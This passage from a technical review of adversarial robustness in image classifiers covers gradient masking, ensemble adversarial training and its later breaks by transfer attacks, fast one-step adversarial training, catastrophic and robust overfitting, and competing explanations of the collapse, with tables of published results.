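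The training also made the attack's output less effective against other networks. One-step examples computed on the ordinary Inception v3 caused 39.2% error on Inception v4, an undefended network, while those computed on the trained Inception v3 caused 31.1%. If the trained network had only learned to recognize ordinary adversarial examples, examples computed on it should have remained as effective against undefended networks. Tramèr and colleagues therefore distinguish the degenerate minimum from overfitting to the training attack.

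They also searched around each of 500 correctly classified images for sets of adversarial perturbations at right angles to one another, using the gradient as a guide. In the trained network, at budgets of 10 or more, the search found none for about 80% of the images. For most of the others, it found at least 90, close to its limit of 100. Since the search depends on the gradient, the empty results fit gradient masking and do not show that those images were safe.

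### The same failure on CIFAR-10

Mądry and colleagues showed how completely models trained on one-step attacks can fail against PGD. They trained a simple CIFAR-10 network and one ten times wider, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The last column gives the average loss on the training examples, which are clean images for ordinary training and adversarial examples for the other two methods.

| Training and network | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Training loss |
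|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, simple | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% | 0.0036 |
| Ordinary, wide | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% | 0.0037 |
| FGSM, simple | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0115 |
| FGSM, wide | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0056 |
| PGD, simple | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% | 1.11 |
| PGD, wide | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% | 0.0218 |

Both FGSM-trained networks were more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones, the sign of label leaking, and both had zero accuracy under PGD. The ordinary networks were slightly more accurate under PGD, so FGSM training added no robustness.

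The training losses are consistent with the degenerate minimum. The simple network's loss fell to 0.0115 with FGSM training but only to 1.11 with PGD training, which is nearly a hundred times higher. The PGD-trained network was the robust one despite its higher loss. The FGSM loss was low because the attack was finding easy examples.

Gradient masking develops during training. In *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, Vivek and Babu (2020) followed a wide CIFAR-10 network as it trained on FGSM examples. After 4,000 training steps, FGSM and PGD raised the loss by similar amounts at a budget of 8/255, so FGSM was still a reasonable approximation of the worst-case attack. After 60,000 steps, the PGD loss was far higher than the FGSM loss.

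They also compared the logits, the raw class scores, that the network gave to one-step and iterative FGSM examples of the same image. The difference was small at first and began to grow after about 8,000 training steps. In a network trained on PGD examples, it stayed small throughout. The finished FGSM-trained network's loss did not rise steadily as the FGSM perturbation grew, whereas the PGD-trained network's loss did. Plots of the loss around an image showed no sharp curvature early in FGSM training but clear curvature at the end.

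Since a random step exposes the masking, training on R+FGSM examples was an obvious thing to try, and Tramèr and colleagues did so on MNIST. Their network's accuracy was above 90% on R+FGSM examples but only 18.0% under 20-step PGD. Wong and colleagues later got much better results by training on a similar attack after tuning its step sizes.

### Training on other networks' adversarial examples

Ensemble adversarial training tries to prevent the degenerate minimum by separating the attack from the network in training. Before training begins, the designers choose one or more ordinary networks and fix their weights. The training program then computes some of its adversarial examples on these outside networks. For an outside network with weights φ, the loss is

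$$L\big(\theta,\ x+\delta(\varphi),\ y\big)$$

where δ(φ) is the one-step perturbation computed on that network. Changing θ has no effect on δ(φ), so the network in training can lower this loss only by classifying the perturbed image better. Because adversarial examples often transfer, the outside perturbations are a reasonable stand-in for the inner maximum.

On ImageNet, the method replaced half of the images in each batch with one-step adversarial examples. It generated each batch's examples from one network, picked at random from the outside networks and the network being trained. With two outside networks, about a third of the adversarial examples therefore still came from the network being trained, and with three, about a quarter.

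In principle, this takes less computation per batch than ordinary one-step adversarial training, because the outside networks' gradients can be computed once in advance. But the examples were harder to learn from and the batches were smaller, so Inception v3 needed 280 passes through the data, compared with 187 for the 2016 network.

Tramèr and colleagues tested the resulting models with 20 transfer attacks. They computed five attacks, including FGSM and PGD, on each of three networks not used in training and on the three combined. The table gives error rates at a budget of 16/256, and the last column shows the error rate for the most successful of the 20 attacks.

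| Network | Sources of training attacks | Clean | White-box one step | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | none | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3 | itself | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3 | itself and two others | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3 | itself and three others | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | none | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
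| Inception ResNet v2 | itself | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | itself and two others | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

The best network, in the last row, had 27.0% error under the most successful of the 20 transfer attacks, 7.4 points above the clean error of the same architecture without adversarial training. An attacker who could choose among all 20 for each image would probably have caused more errors.

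Adding a third outside network to Inception v3's training barely improved its resistance to transfer attacks. It also made the white-box one-step attack much more effective, since fewer of the training examples were generated from Inception v3 itself. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the main benefit came from generating attacks on networks other than the one being trained, and that using a variety of these networks added little.

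The gradients also became more informative. For Inception ResNet v2, the one-step attack reached 14% of the loss found by an iterative attack, up from 8% when the network had trained only on its own adversarial examples. Two gradient steps again worked better than a random step followed by a gradient step.

However, reducing gradient masking did not make the networks robust to white-box attacks. Tramèr and colleagues themselves reported that the networks had about the same error as the 2016 network under iterative attacks and under one-step attacks with a random start. Mądry and colleagues also judged the method ineffective against white-box attacks, because PGD could reliably find adversarial examples for such networks.

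### What the method was supposed to resist

Tramèr and colleagues claimed robustness only to black-box attacks. They assumed an attacker who knows the training method, the training data and the architectures of all the networks, but who doesn't know the trained weights and can't query the defended network. Defeating that network with white-box PGD therefore shows how limited the defense is but does not disprove their claim. An attacker who could query the network and see its class scores might estimate the gradient from small changes in those scores and then use R+FGSM. They mentioned this possibility but did not test it.

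They supported the claim with a theorem about new transfer attacks. If the network resists the fixed attacks used in training, its error under a new attack is bounded, as long as the new attack is not "much stronger" on average. The theorem formalizes this condition with a distance between the old and new attacks. Roughly, the distance is small when networks that are more robust to the old attacks are also more robust to the new one. The theorem thus offers little protection if someone finds a much better way to make adversarial examples transfer.

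This gap seemed minor at the time because one-step attacks transferred best in their tests. Iterative attacks transferred less well because they exploited details of the network they were computed on. An attack as strong as an iterative one that also transferred well would be much more dangerous.

### First place in a contest, then 56th

The first large test against outside attackers was a 2017 contest at NIPS, the machine learning conference now called NeurIPS. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the contest. Teams submitted attack programs and defended classifiers, and the organizers ran every attack against every defense. For each batch of 100 images, attacks could change each pixel value by at most 4, 8, 12 or 16 on the 255-step scale. A defense's score was its average accuracy over all attacks.

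The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 was a baseline in the contest. In the first development round, it placed first of 70 submissions with a score of 95.3%, and the runner-up scored 89.9%. Its clean accuracy on the contest's images was 97.9% because the organizers had chosen easy ones. Tramèr and colleagues then published the network's weights, so attackers in later rounds could compute white-box attacks on it.

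In the final round, the same network came 56th of 107 defenses. Its average score was 77.3%, but its accuracy under the most damaging attack was 1.86%. These results don't fairly test the original claim, because attackers now had the weights. The winning attack, described in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), computed its examples using eight networks, including three published ensemble-trained networks.

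Many teams also built their defenses on the published network. The runner-up randomly resized and padded images before passing them to the network, an approach that Athalye and colleagues later broke. Another team randomly perturbed images before passing them to the same network, and kept at least 53.6% accuracy under every submitted attack, a minimum that no other defense in the contest exceeded. The overall winner, which removed perturbations with a separate denoising network, averaged 95.3% accuracy but fell to 11.8% under one attack.

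### Better transfer attacks

The winning attack changed how an iterative attack chooses its direction. Instead of using only the current gradient, it keeps a running total g of earlier gradients:

$$g^{t+1}=\mu\,g^t+\frac{\nabla_xL(x^t,y)}{\|\nabla_xL(x^t,y)\|_1},\qquad x^{t+1}=x^t+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(g^{t+1})$$

The division scales every gradient to the same size, and μ controls how much the attack retains of past gradients. Directions that recur from step to step add up, while those that keep changing partly cancel. In the organizers' report, the winning team explains that momentum helps the attack avoid poor local maxima that fool only the network used to compute it. The team also combined the logits of several networks, so that a successful perturbation had to work on all of them.

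Later attacks reduced this dependence on the source network further. One computes each gradient on a randomly transformed copy of the image. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) combined this method with momentum and tested it on the contest's best defenses and official baselines. The combined attack had an average success rate of 73.0%, compared with 66.4% for the contest's winning attack. Another attack smooths a single gradient to approximate combining the gradients from many slightly shifted copies of the image, which takes little extra computation.

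*Skip Connections Matter* (2020) instead changed how the gradient passes through the source network. Many image classifiers consist of blocks that each take an input z and output z + f(z), where f(z) is a computed correction. The gradient through one block is then 1 + f′(z), where the 1 comes from the direct path, or skip connection. The attack multiplies f′(z) by a number γ between 0 and 1, giving more weight to the direct paths. Perturbations computed this way transfer better, possibly because the direct paths carry simple image features that different networks share.

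The table shows success rates at a budget of 16/255 for attacks computed on three ordinary networks. The target is Inception ResNet v2 with and without ensemble adversarial training.

| Transfer attack | Ordinary | Ensemble-trained |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 53.9% | 23.5% |
| Momentum | 76.5% | 39.3% |
| Random transformations | 81.1% | 46.4% |
| Shifted copies | 56.8% | 66.2% |
| Random transformations and skip connections | 88.3% | 66.4% |
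| Shifted copies and skip connections | not reported | 77.8% |

The attacks took 10 steps against the ordinary network and 20 against the ensemble-trained one, so the columns are not exactly comparable. Ensemble training clearly helped against PGD, momentum and random transformations. But the attack with shifted copies, which its designers had developed against such defenses, was more successful on the defended network than on the ordinary one. Under the best attack in each column, accuracy was about 12% without the defense and 22% with it.

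The strongest transfer attack in the original paper had left the same defended network with 73% accuracy, at almost the same perturbation budget. The later test also used easier images, since it included only those that all the source networks classified correctly. Unlike the result in the contest's final round, the later result is a break within the stated threat model, because the attackers used neither the network's weights nor queries to it.

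Dong and colleagues had already fooled the ensemble-trained network on 78.0% of images a year earlier, in 2019, according to *Skip Connections Matter*. They combined shifted copies of each image with random transformations and used six source networks instead of three.

In April 2020, Tramèr and colleagues added a section on these attacks to their paper. They reported the 22% figure and changed "strong robustness" in the abstract to "stronger robustness", but maintained that ensemble training still improved resistance to the new attacks. By then, other researchers had trained ImageNet networks on multi-step attacks and achieved some robustness even in the white-box setting. Tramèr and colleagues wrote that this work had superseded their own results.

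## Fast adversarial training and its sudden collapse

By 2019, training on multi-step attacks was the accepted way to get white-box robustness, but few groups had the hardware to do the extra gradient computations on large datasets. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports that the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues took about four days to train on one graphics processor, and that two earlier ImageNet projects had needed 53 and 128 processors. One-step training took much less computation, and within a year two groups found ways to make it produce networks that withstood PGD. Both methods work only up to a certain perturbation budget, beyond which the network can lose all its robustness within a single epoch.

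### "Free" adversarial training

Ordinary training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. The same backward pass through the network can also give the gradient with respect to the image, at almost no extra cost. Shafahi and colleagues used this second gradient for the attack. For each batch, their program repeats these steps m times:

$$g_\theta=\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x+\delta,y),\qquad g_x=\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$$

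$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\tau\,g_\theta,\qquad \delta\leftarrow\mathrm{clip}\big(\delta+\varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}(g_x),\,-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon\big)$$

τ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. The first line computes both gradients in one pass. The second line updates the weights, then moves the perturbation by a full-size FGSM step and clips the result to the budget. Over m repetitions, the perturbation gets m gradient steps, as in PGD, but the weights change between steps.

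The program divides the number of passes through the data by m to keep the total computation constant. With m = 8, 200 epochs become 25 passes, and in each pass the network trains on every batch eight times in a row. The program carries the perturbation over from one batch to the next, so the attack on the new images starts from the pattern left over from the old ones. *SORA* (2026) links this choice to universal adversarial perturbations, which are single patterns that fool a network on many images.

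On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, "free" training that repeated each batch eight times (m = 8) took 785 minutes, compared with 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for seven-step PGD training. Under 20-step PGD with ten restarts, the "free"-trained network kept 46.33% accuracy and the PGD-trained network 45.53%. Repeating each batch only twice gave 33.41%. On ImageNet at 2/255, Shafahi and colleagues reached about 43% accuracy under PGD after less than 50 hours of training on four processors. At 4/255, the method fell behind two-step PGD training, with 31.8% accuracy compared with 36.3%, but the PGD training took about three and a half times as long.

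### FGSM from a random start

Wong and colleagues asked why "free" training resisted PGD when FGSM training did not, although both use full-size one-step moves. They noticed that "free" training starts each attack from the previous perturbation, whereas plain FGSM starts from the unaltered image. A perturbation made for other images seemed unlikely to be a good starting point in itself, so they guessed that any nonzero start would do. Their algorithm has four lines for each batch:

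1. δ ← Uniform(−ε, ε)
2. δ ← δ + α · sign(∇L(θ, x + δ, y)), with the gradient taken with respect to δ
3. δ ← max(min(δ, ε), −ε)
4. θ ← θ − τ · ∇L(θ, x + δ, y), with the gradient taken with respect to θ

The first line draws a random change within the budget for each pixel value. The second takes one gradient step of size α, using the gradient at the randomly altered image. The third cuts any change that exceeds the budget back to the limit. The fourth does an ordinary weight update on the resulting image.

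The step size α determines how much of the budget the attack uses. When ε = 8/255, the perturbation to each pixel value starts somewhere between −8/255 and 8/255. If the gradient is positive, a step of 8/255 takes the perturbation to the upper limit only if it started at 0 or above, which happens about half the time. A step of 10/255 takes it to the limit if it started at −2/255 or above, which happens about 62% of the time. A step of 16/255 takes every pixel value to the limit, so the full perturbation is as large as a plain FGSM perturbation.

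Wong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a mid-sized image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with each variant. The table gives averages over three runs at a budget of 8/255, and the attack is PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts.

| Training method | Clean | PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, zero start | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| FGSM, start from previous batch's perturbation | 86.02% | 42.37% | 12.2 |
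| FGSM, random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| FGSM, random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| FGSM, random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| "Free", m = 8 | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.9 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

The second row supports their guess, since a leftover perturbation works almost as well as a random one. The new method resembles R+FGSM, which Tramèr and colleagues had already tried in training, but its random start covers the whole budget and its gradient step is larger. On MNIST, these changes raised average robust accuracy over ten runs from 34.58% to 86.21% and reduced the standard deviation from 36 points to less than one.

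Wong and colleagues said their method was as effective as PGD training. This is true compared with the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had published, but that figure came from a different network and a weaker attack. The best one-step result is 4.6 points lower than that of PGD training with the same network and attack.

Most of the speedup that Wong and colleagues reported came from changes other than the one-step attack. They borrowed two techniques from a contest in fast training: a learning rate that rises and then falls over a few dozen epochs, and half-precision arithmetic. With these, the one-step method reached 45% robust accuracy in 6.3 minutes, while the original PGD code took 4,966 minutes on the same hardware. But PGD training with the same techniques and the smaller network reached 45% in 17.5 minutes, so the one-step attack itself made training only about three times faster.

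### Exact verification on MNIST

Because FGSM training had failed before, a good score under PGD could have been another case of gradient masking. Wong and colleagues therefore checked two small MNIST networks with mixed-integer linear programming. In this method, a solver determines exactly whether any perturbation within the budget changes the label by solving a set of equations and inequalities. It does not use the network's gradients, so masking cannot affect the result.

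One network was trained with the one-step random-start method and another with 40-step PGD, both at a budget of 0.3. At a budget of 0.1, the solver proved 96.8% of test images safe for the one-step network and 96.7% for the PGD network. Accuracy under PGD attacks at the same budget had been 97.53% and 97.66%, respectively, so the attacks had overstated robustness by less than one percentage point.

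This is strong evidence that one-step training can give real robustness, but only for small networks, an easy dataset and perturbations a third the size of those used in training. The problem was too large for the solver at a perturbation size of 0.3 and for any network trained on CIFAR-10, so the evidence in those cases still comes from attacks.

### How the collapse unfolds

Two FGSM-trained networks in the CIFAR-10 table have a robust accuracy of 0.00%. Wong and colleagues found that these networks had become fairly robust during training and then lost all their robustness within a couple of epochs, even on the training images. They named this catastrophic overfitting and suggested that it had caused earlier attempts at FGSM training to fail.

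Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked the collapse of a ResNet-18 trained with plain FGSM at 8/255. For most of the run, FGSM was almost as strong an attack as PGD, with the average PGD loss at most 1.05 times the FGSM loss. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. The gradients at nearby points, which had been nearly parallel, became nearly perpendicular.

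Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, repeated plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 over 100 epochs and saved the weights every 25 batches. The collapse came between epochs 19 and 21 in all three runs. Accuracy under ten-step PGD, measured once per epoch, dropped from 45% to 0.5% between consecutive measurements. The saved weights show that the drop took about 75 batches, roughly a fifth of an epoch.

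About 16% of the initially robust images lost their robustness at least 100 batches before the median image did, and these tended to be images that the network had classified by a narrow margin. Pan defines a run as collapsed if validation accuracy under ten-step PGD falls by more than 30 points in one epoch and stays below 10% for the next three, while FGSM accuracy remains above 30%.

### Why the training log looks healthy

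One-step training code normally logs the loss on FGSM examples and perhaps the accuracy on FGSM and clean images. None of these metrics gets worse during the collapse. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run, FGSM accuracy doubled. In Pan's run, clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% within 100 batches, while accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%.

The training loss does not reveal the collapse because, as in the degenerate minimum, it is computed only at the points FGSM finds. Pan compared collapsed weights with a running average of the weights from earlier in the same run, which was still robust. Along the straight line between the two sets of weights, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, while 69% to 77% of the robustness disappeared.

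A careful reader of the log could still become suspicious, since a sudden doubling of FGSM accuracy is implausible, but a weak attack can seem to confirm the improvement. When Pan tested the collapsing network with three PGD steps of 2/255 each, measured accuracy rose to 86%. The ten-step attack on the same weights showed that the network was no longer robust.

### The budgets at which each method fails

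Wong and colleagues had tested the random start on CIFAR-10 only at 8/255, the usual budget for that dataset. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained networks at every budget from 1/255 to 16/255 in steps of 1/255, with five runs each, and tested each network at the budget used to train it. Plain FGSM training worked up to 6/255. Adding the random start, with the recommended step of 1.25ε, extended this to 9/255, just above the budget Wong and colleagues had tested, but at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was 0%.

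They also tested "free" training and two-step PGD training, and used a second dataset, SVHN, made up of photographs of house numbers. The table gives average accuracy under 50-step PGD with ten restarts, without early stopping. A figure after ± is the standard deviation over the five runs, shown where it exceeds two points.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | SVHN, 8/255 | SVHN, 12/255 |
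|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, zero start | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM, random start | 45.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| "Free", m = 8 | 45.9% | 0.0% | 43.2% ± 12.3 | 18.5% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 48.4% | 9.9% ± 14.0 | 47.3% | 14.3% ± 13.3 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 50.0% | 33.2% | 52.1% | 38.3% |

"Free" training and two-step PGD also collapse, though at larger budgets than FGSM. For two-step PGD at 16/255, the standard deviation is larger than the average because some runs collapsed and others did not. A single successful run near the budget where a method starts to collapse is therefore poor evidence that the method is safe there. The 18.5% for "free" training on SVHN comes from a different failure, in which all five networks gave every image the same label.

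The limit also depends on the data. On SVHN the random start failed at 8/255, where it had worked on CIFAR-10.

The length of training matters too. Wong and colleagues had trained for 30 epochs. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, used the same random start but trained for 200 epochs, with two sudden cuts to the learning rate. At a budget of 8/255, the recommended step size of 10/255 now led to collapse, and they had to reduce it to 7/255. The original experiments had probably ended before the collapse could begin.

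### A reversal on ImageNet

On ImageNet, Wong and colleagues reported 43.43% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 2/255 and 30.18% at 4/255. "Free" training reached 43.28% and 31.08% but took 52 hours, compared with 12 for their method. These results seemed to show that the random start also worked at large scale.

As a control, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with plain FGSM, without a random start. This training did not collapse at these budgets either, and its accuracy under PGD was slightly higher in both cases.

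| Budget | FGSM, zero start | FGSM, random start |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 42.1% | 41.1% |
| 4/255 | 30.6% | 27.8% |
| 6/255 | 20.6% | 0.1% |

At 6/255 the order is reversed from CIFAR-10. The network with the random start collapsed after about three epochs, and the one without it stayed robust. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not have the resources to repeat the ImageNet runs with other random seeds, so this result may be partly chance. Still, the first two rows show that the ImageNet successes of 2020 were no evidence for the random start, because those budgets were too small to cause a collapse even without it.

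### Early stopping and what it costs

The network is fairly robust until the collapse, so the simplest remedy is to stop training early. At the end of each epoch, Wong and colleagues ran a five-step PGD attack on one batch of training images, which added very little computation. If accuracy on that batch suddenly dropped, they ended the run and went back to the network saved before the drop.

With early stopping, the two FGSM variants that had ended at 0.00% accuracy under PGD reached 38.86% (zero start) and 40.38% (step size of 16/255). Their clean accuracy was only about 71%, roughly 14 points below that of the random-start networks that completed training.

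The timing of the collapse explains much of this loss. The zero-start run stopped after 7.9 minutes instead of 12.4, while the learning rate was still more than half its maximum. Networks usually gain a good deal of accuracy near the end of training, when the weight updates become small, and this run stopped before that phase.

Even with early stopping, the random-start method falls further behind PGD training at larger perturbation budgets. At a budget of 16/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured 22.24% accuracy under PGD for the random-start method and 30.65% for ten-step PGD training, both stopped early by the same rule.

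More recent experiments show a similar pattern. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with more than twenty methods, all on the same 100-epoch schedule, and kept the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy under ten-step PGD. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, averaged over three runs.

| Training method | Clean | AutoAttack | Minutes |
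|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, zero start | 69.2% | 37.3% ± 0.3 | 33 |
| FGSM, random start | 77.7% | 43.1% ± 5.3 | 32 |
| "Free" | 75.2% | 44.3% ± 0.2 | 33 |
| PGD | 85.4% | 44.3% ± 0.1 | 116 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.4% | 50.5% ± 0.2 | 117 |

Weight averaging keeps a running average of the weights and uses it as the final network. Pan and Yao also used it for the one-step methods, so the last row is the fairer comparison. Choosing the best checkpoint gives plain FGSM training some robustness, but it is 13 points behind in both columns. The random start does better on average but varies widely between runs.

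Early stopping also works only if the validation check detects the collapse. In one of Pan's runs with a modified one-step method, validation accuracy under ten-step PGD stayed high even though the network was no longer robust on the test set.

### Robust overfitting is a different problem

Models can also lose robustness during PGD training, a decline that Rice and colleagues named robust overfitting. They trained a CIFAR-10 network for 200 epochs against ten-step PGD at 8/255. Robust accuracy on the test set peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first learning-rate cut at epoch 100, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, even as robustness on the training images kept improving. They saw the same decline on SVHN, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

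Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, found a similar rise and decline, with the best network at epoch 108 of 200. The decline was slight at a budget of 2/255 and larger at 8/255. They propose that the network gradually stops using features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. These features help rule out classes that lack them, but they also raise the score of a wrong class that shares them, so training eventually suppresses them to lower the loss further.

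Attacking the training images distinguishes catastrophic overfitting from robust overfitting. After catastrophic overfitting, a strong multi-step attack succeeds on both training and test images, because the network has adapted to a weak attack. In robust overfitting, the network still withstands the training attack on the training images, but this robustness generalizes less and less to new images. The training attack does not cause this decline, and a stronger attack on the training images would not reveal it.

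Early stopping also sacrifices much less clean accuracy when used against robust overfitting than against catastrophic overfitting. In Rice and colleagues' CIFAR-10 run, the most robust network had 86.1% clean accuracy and the final one had 86.6%, so stopping at peak robustness lost half a percentage point. By epoch 100 the network had already learned most of what it would learn about clean images, whereas catastrophic overfitting can occur much earlier in training.

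One-step training can suffer from both sudden collapse and a more gradual loss of robust accuracy. When Rice and colleagues reduced the step size to 7/255, their network no longer collapsed, but its robust accuracy still fell from a peak of 46.3% to 40.2% by the end of training.

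## What causes catastrophic overfitting

A collapsed network has reached the degenerate minimum, where FGSM returns harmless perturbations and the training loss stays low. This does not explain why a network that has trained normally for about twenty epochs suddenly collapses, or why a random start delays the collapse. Since 2020, researchers have attributed the collapse to the attack, the training images and the movement of the weights, and some of their experiments also test competing explanations.

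### Variety of perturbations

Wong and colleagues thought the random start helped by making the training perturbations more varied. Plain FGSM always produces perturbations at the corners of the budget, where each entry of δ is either −ε or ε. With a random start and a step of 1.25ε, more than a third of the entries end up between the two limits. On this view, a network trained only on corners may learn to withstand only corner perturbations.

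Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested whether training on corners causes the collapse. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with ten-step PGD, but moved each perturbation to a corner before training on it. The networks did not collapse. They averaged 50.64% accuracy under PGD over five runs, compared with 50.48% for unrestricted PGD training and 0.00% for plain FGSM training.

So training needs an attack that finds corners where the loss is high, rather than perturbations from inside the budget. The experiment does not rule out a weaker version of the idea. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the budget around it has 2³⁰⁷² corners, and those that PGD finds may be more varied than those that FGSM finds.

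### Length of perturbations

Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed instead that the random start helps by making perturbations shorter. They measured length in the ordinary way, as the square root of the sum of the squared entries. With d pixel values, a plain FGSM perturbation has length ε√d. For a random start followed by a step of size α, where α is at most 2ε, they proved this bound on the expected length:

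$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta\|_2\ \le\ \sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}}$$

The recommended step, α = 1.25ε, can be worked out by hand. Take a pixel value whose gradient is positive. Its random start lies anywhere between −ε and ε, so after the step it lies between 0.25ε and 2.25ε. In 62.5% of cases it is above ε, and clipping brings it back to ε. In the other 37.5% it is spread evenly between 0.25ε and ε, where the average square is 0.4375ε². The overall average square is

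$$0.625\,\varepsilon^2+0.375\times0.4375\,\varepsilon^2\approx0.789\,\varepsilon^2$$

The square root of 0.789 is about 0.89, so at a budget of 8/255, random-start perturbations are about as long as those of plain FGSM with a step of 7/255. The formula gives the full length ε√d at α = 2ε, the step size at which Wong and colleagues' random-start network collapsed.

Length matters because FGSM treats the loss as a straight line. A better approximation has one more term:

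$$L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+g^{\top}\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta$$

Here g is the gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes from point to point. FGSM omits the last term, and the resulting error grows with the square of the perturbation's length. Shortening a perturbation by 11% therefore reduces the error by about 21%.

If the random start works only by shortening perturbations, plain FGSM with a shorter step should do equally well. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained networks this way and attacked them with PGD at the full budget of 8/255. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 reached 45.35% accuracy, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start, while plain FGSM with the full step reached 36.35%.

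All three cases used early stopping, so this comparison shows the networks' best robustness, not whether training was stable. The results without early stopping fit the explanation less well. At a budget of 9/255, random-start perturbations have an average length of about 0.89 × 9/255, or 8/255, which matches plain FGSM at a budget of 8/255. Yet training with the random start did not collapse at 9/255, while plain FGSM training did at 8/255.

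*SORA* points out a clearer counterexample, N-FGSM, a one-step method that de Jorge and colleagues proposed in 2022. N-FGSM starts from noise of up to twice the budget, adds a full FGSM step and does not clip the result to the budget. The average squared perturbation per coordinate is (2ε)²/3 + ε², or about 2.33ε², so its perturbations are about 1.5 times as long as those of plain FGSM. N-FGSM still avoids collapse at budgets where plain FGSM fails, although it should collapse sooner if long perturbations were the cause.

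### Overfitting to one step size

*SORA* also points to a lack of variety, in this case in step size. It proposes that a network trained with one fixed, fairly large step learns to withstand that step size but remains vulnerable to other step sizes in the same direction. The paper calls this epsilon overfitting.

The evidence comes from moving test images different distances along the FGSM direction, including backwards, and measuring the accuracy of a collapsed network trained at 8/255. Accuracy fell sharply at 2/255 and −6/255 but stayed high at 6/255 and −2/255. So adversarial examples lay on the line that FGSM follows, but the full-size training step jumped over them.

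This measurement was made after the network collapsed, so it cannot show what caused the collapse. *SORA* also describes a training method that varies the step size, and the paper tests what each part contributes on PathMNIST, a medical image dataset. The full method reached 45.56% accuracy under ten-step PGD. Accuracy was 45.35% without random variation in the step size across pixel values, and 17.23% without the rule that adapts the step size to the curvature of the loss.

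Adapting the step therefore contributed about 28 points, and random variation almost nothing. Adaptation varies the step size from batch to batch, which fits epsilon overfitting. It also shortens the step when the loss is strongly curved, so the result supports Andriushchenko and Flammarion's point about the straight-line approximation at least as well.

### Concentrated gradients

Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, suggest that the collapse also depends on how unevenly the gradient is distributed over the pixels. If a few entries of the gradient are much larger than the rest, most of an FGSM perturbation does little to raise the predicted loss. They measure this with a version of the participation ratio, a quantity from physics:

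$$PR_1=\left(\frac{\sum_i|g_i|}{\sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}}\right)^{2}$$

PR₁ equals d when all d gradient entries have the same size and 1 when only one is nonzero. The cosine of the angle between the gradient and the FGSM perturbation is √(PR₁/d). If 48 of the 3,072 gradient entries for a CIFAR-10 image are equally large and the others are negligible, PR₁ is about 48 and the cosine is about 0.125, so the perturbation is nearly perpendicular to the gradient.

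One hypothesis is that the collapse occurs when gradients are concentrated and the perturbation is limited per pixel. In the supporting experiments, a large CIFAR-10 network collapsed under a limit of 8/255 on each pixel change, but not under a limit of 32/255 on the perturbation's total length (L2 norm). However, a plain FGSM perturbation at 8/255 per pixel has a total length of about 443/255, nearly 14 times the second limit, so the comparison can't separate the effect of concentrated gradients from that of length.

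### Gradient alignment and the shape of the loss

Length, step size and concentration all affect how well FGSM's straight-line approximation works. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the approximation more directly, using gradient alignment:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_xL(\theta,x,y),\ \nabla_xL(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big]$$

η is a random perturbation within the budget. The measure compares the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point nearby and averages the cosine over many images. A value of 1 means that the gradient points the same way throughout the budget, so FGSM works well. A value near 0 means that the gradient at the image reveals almost nothing about the gradient a short distance away.

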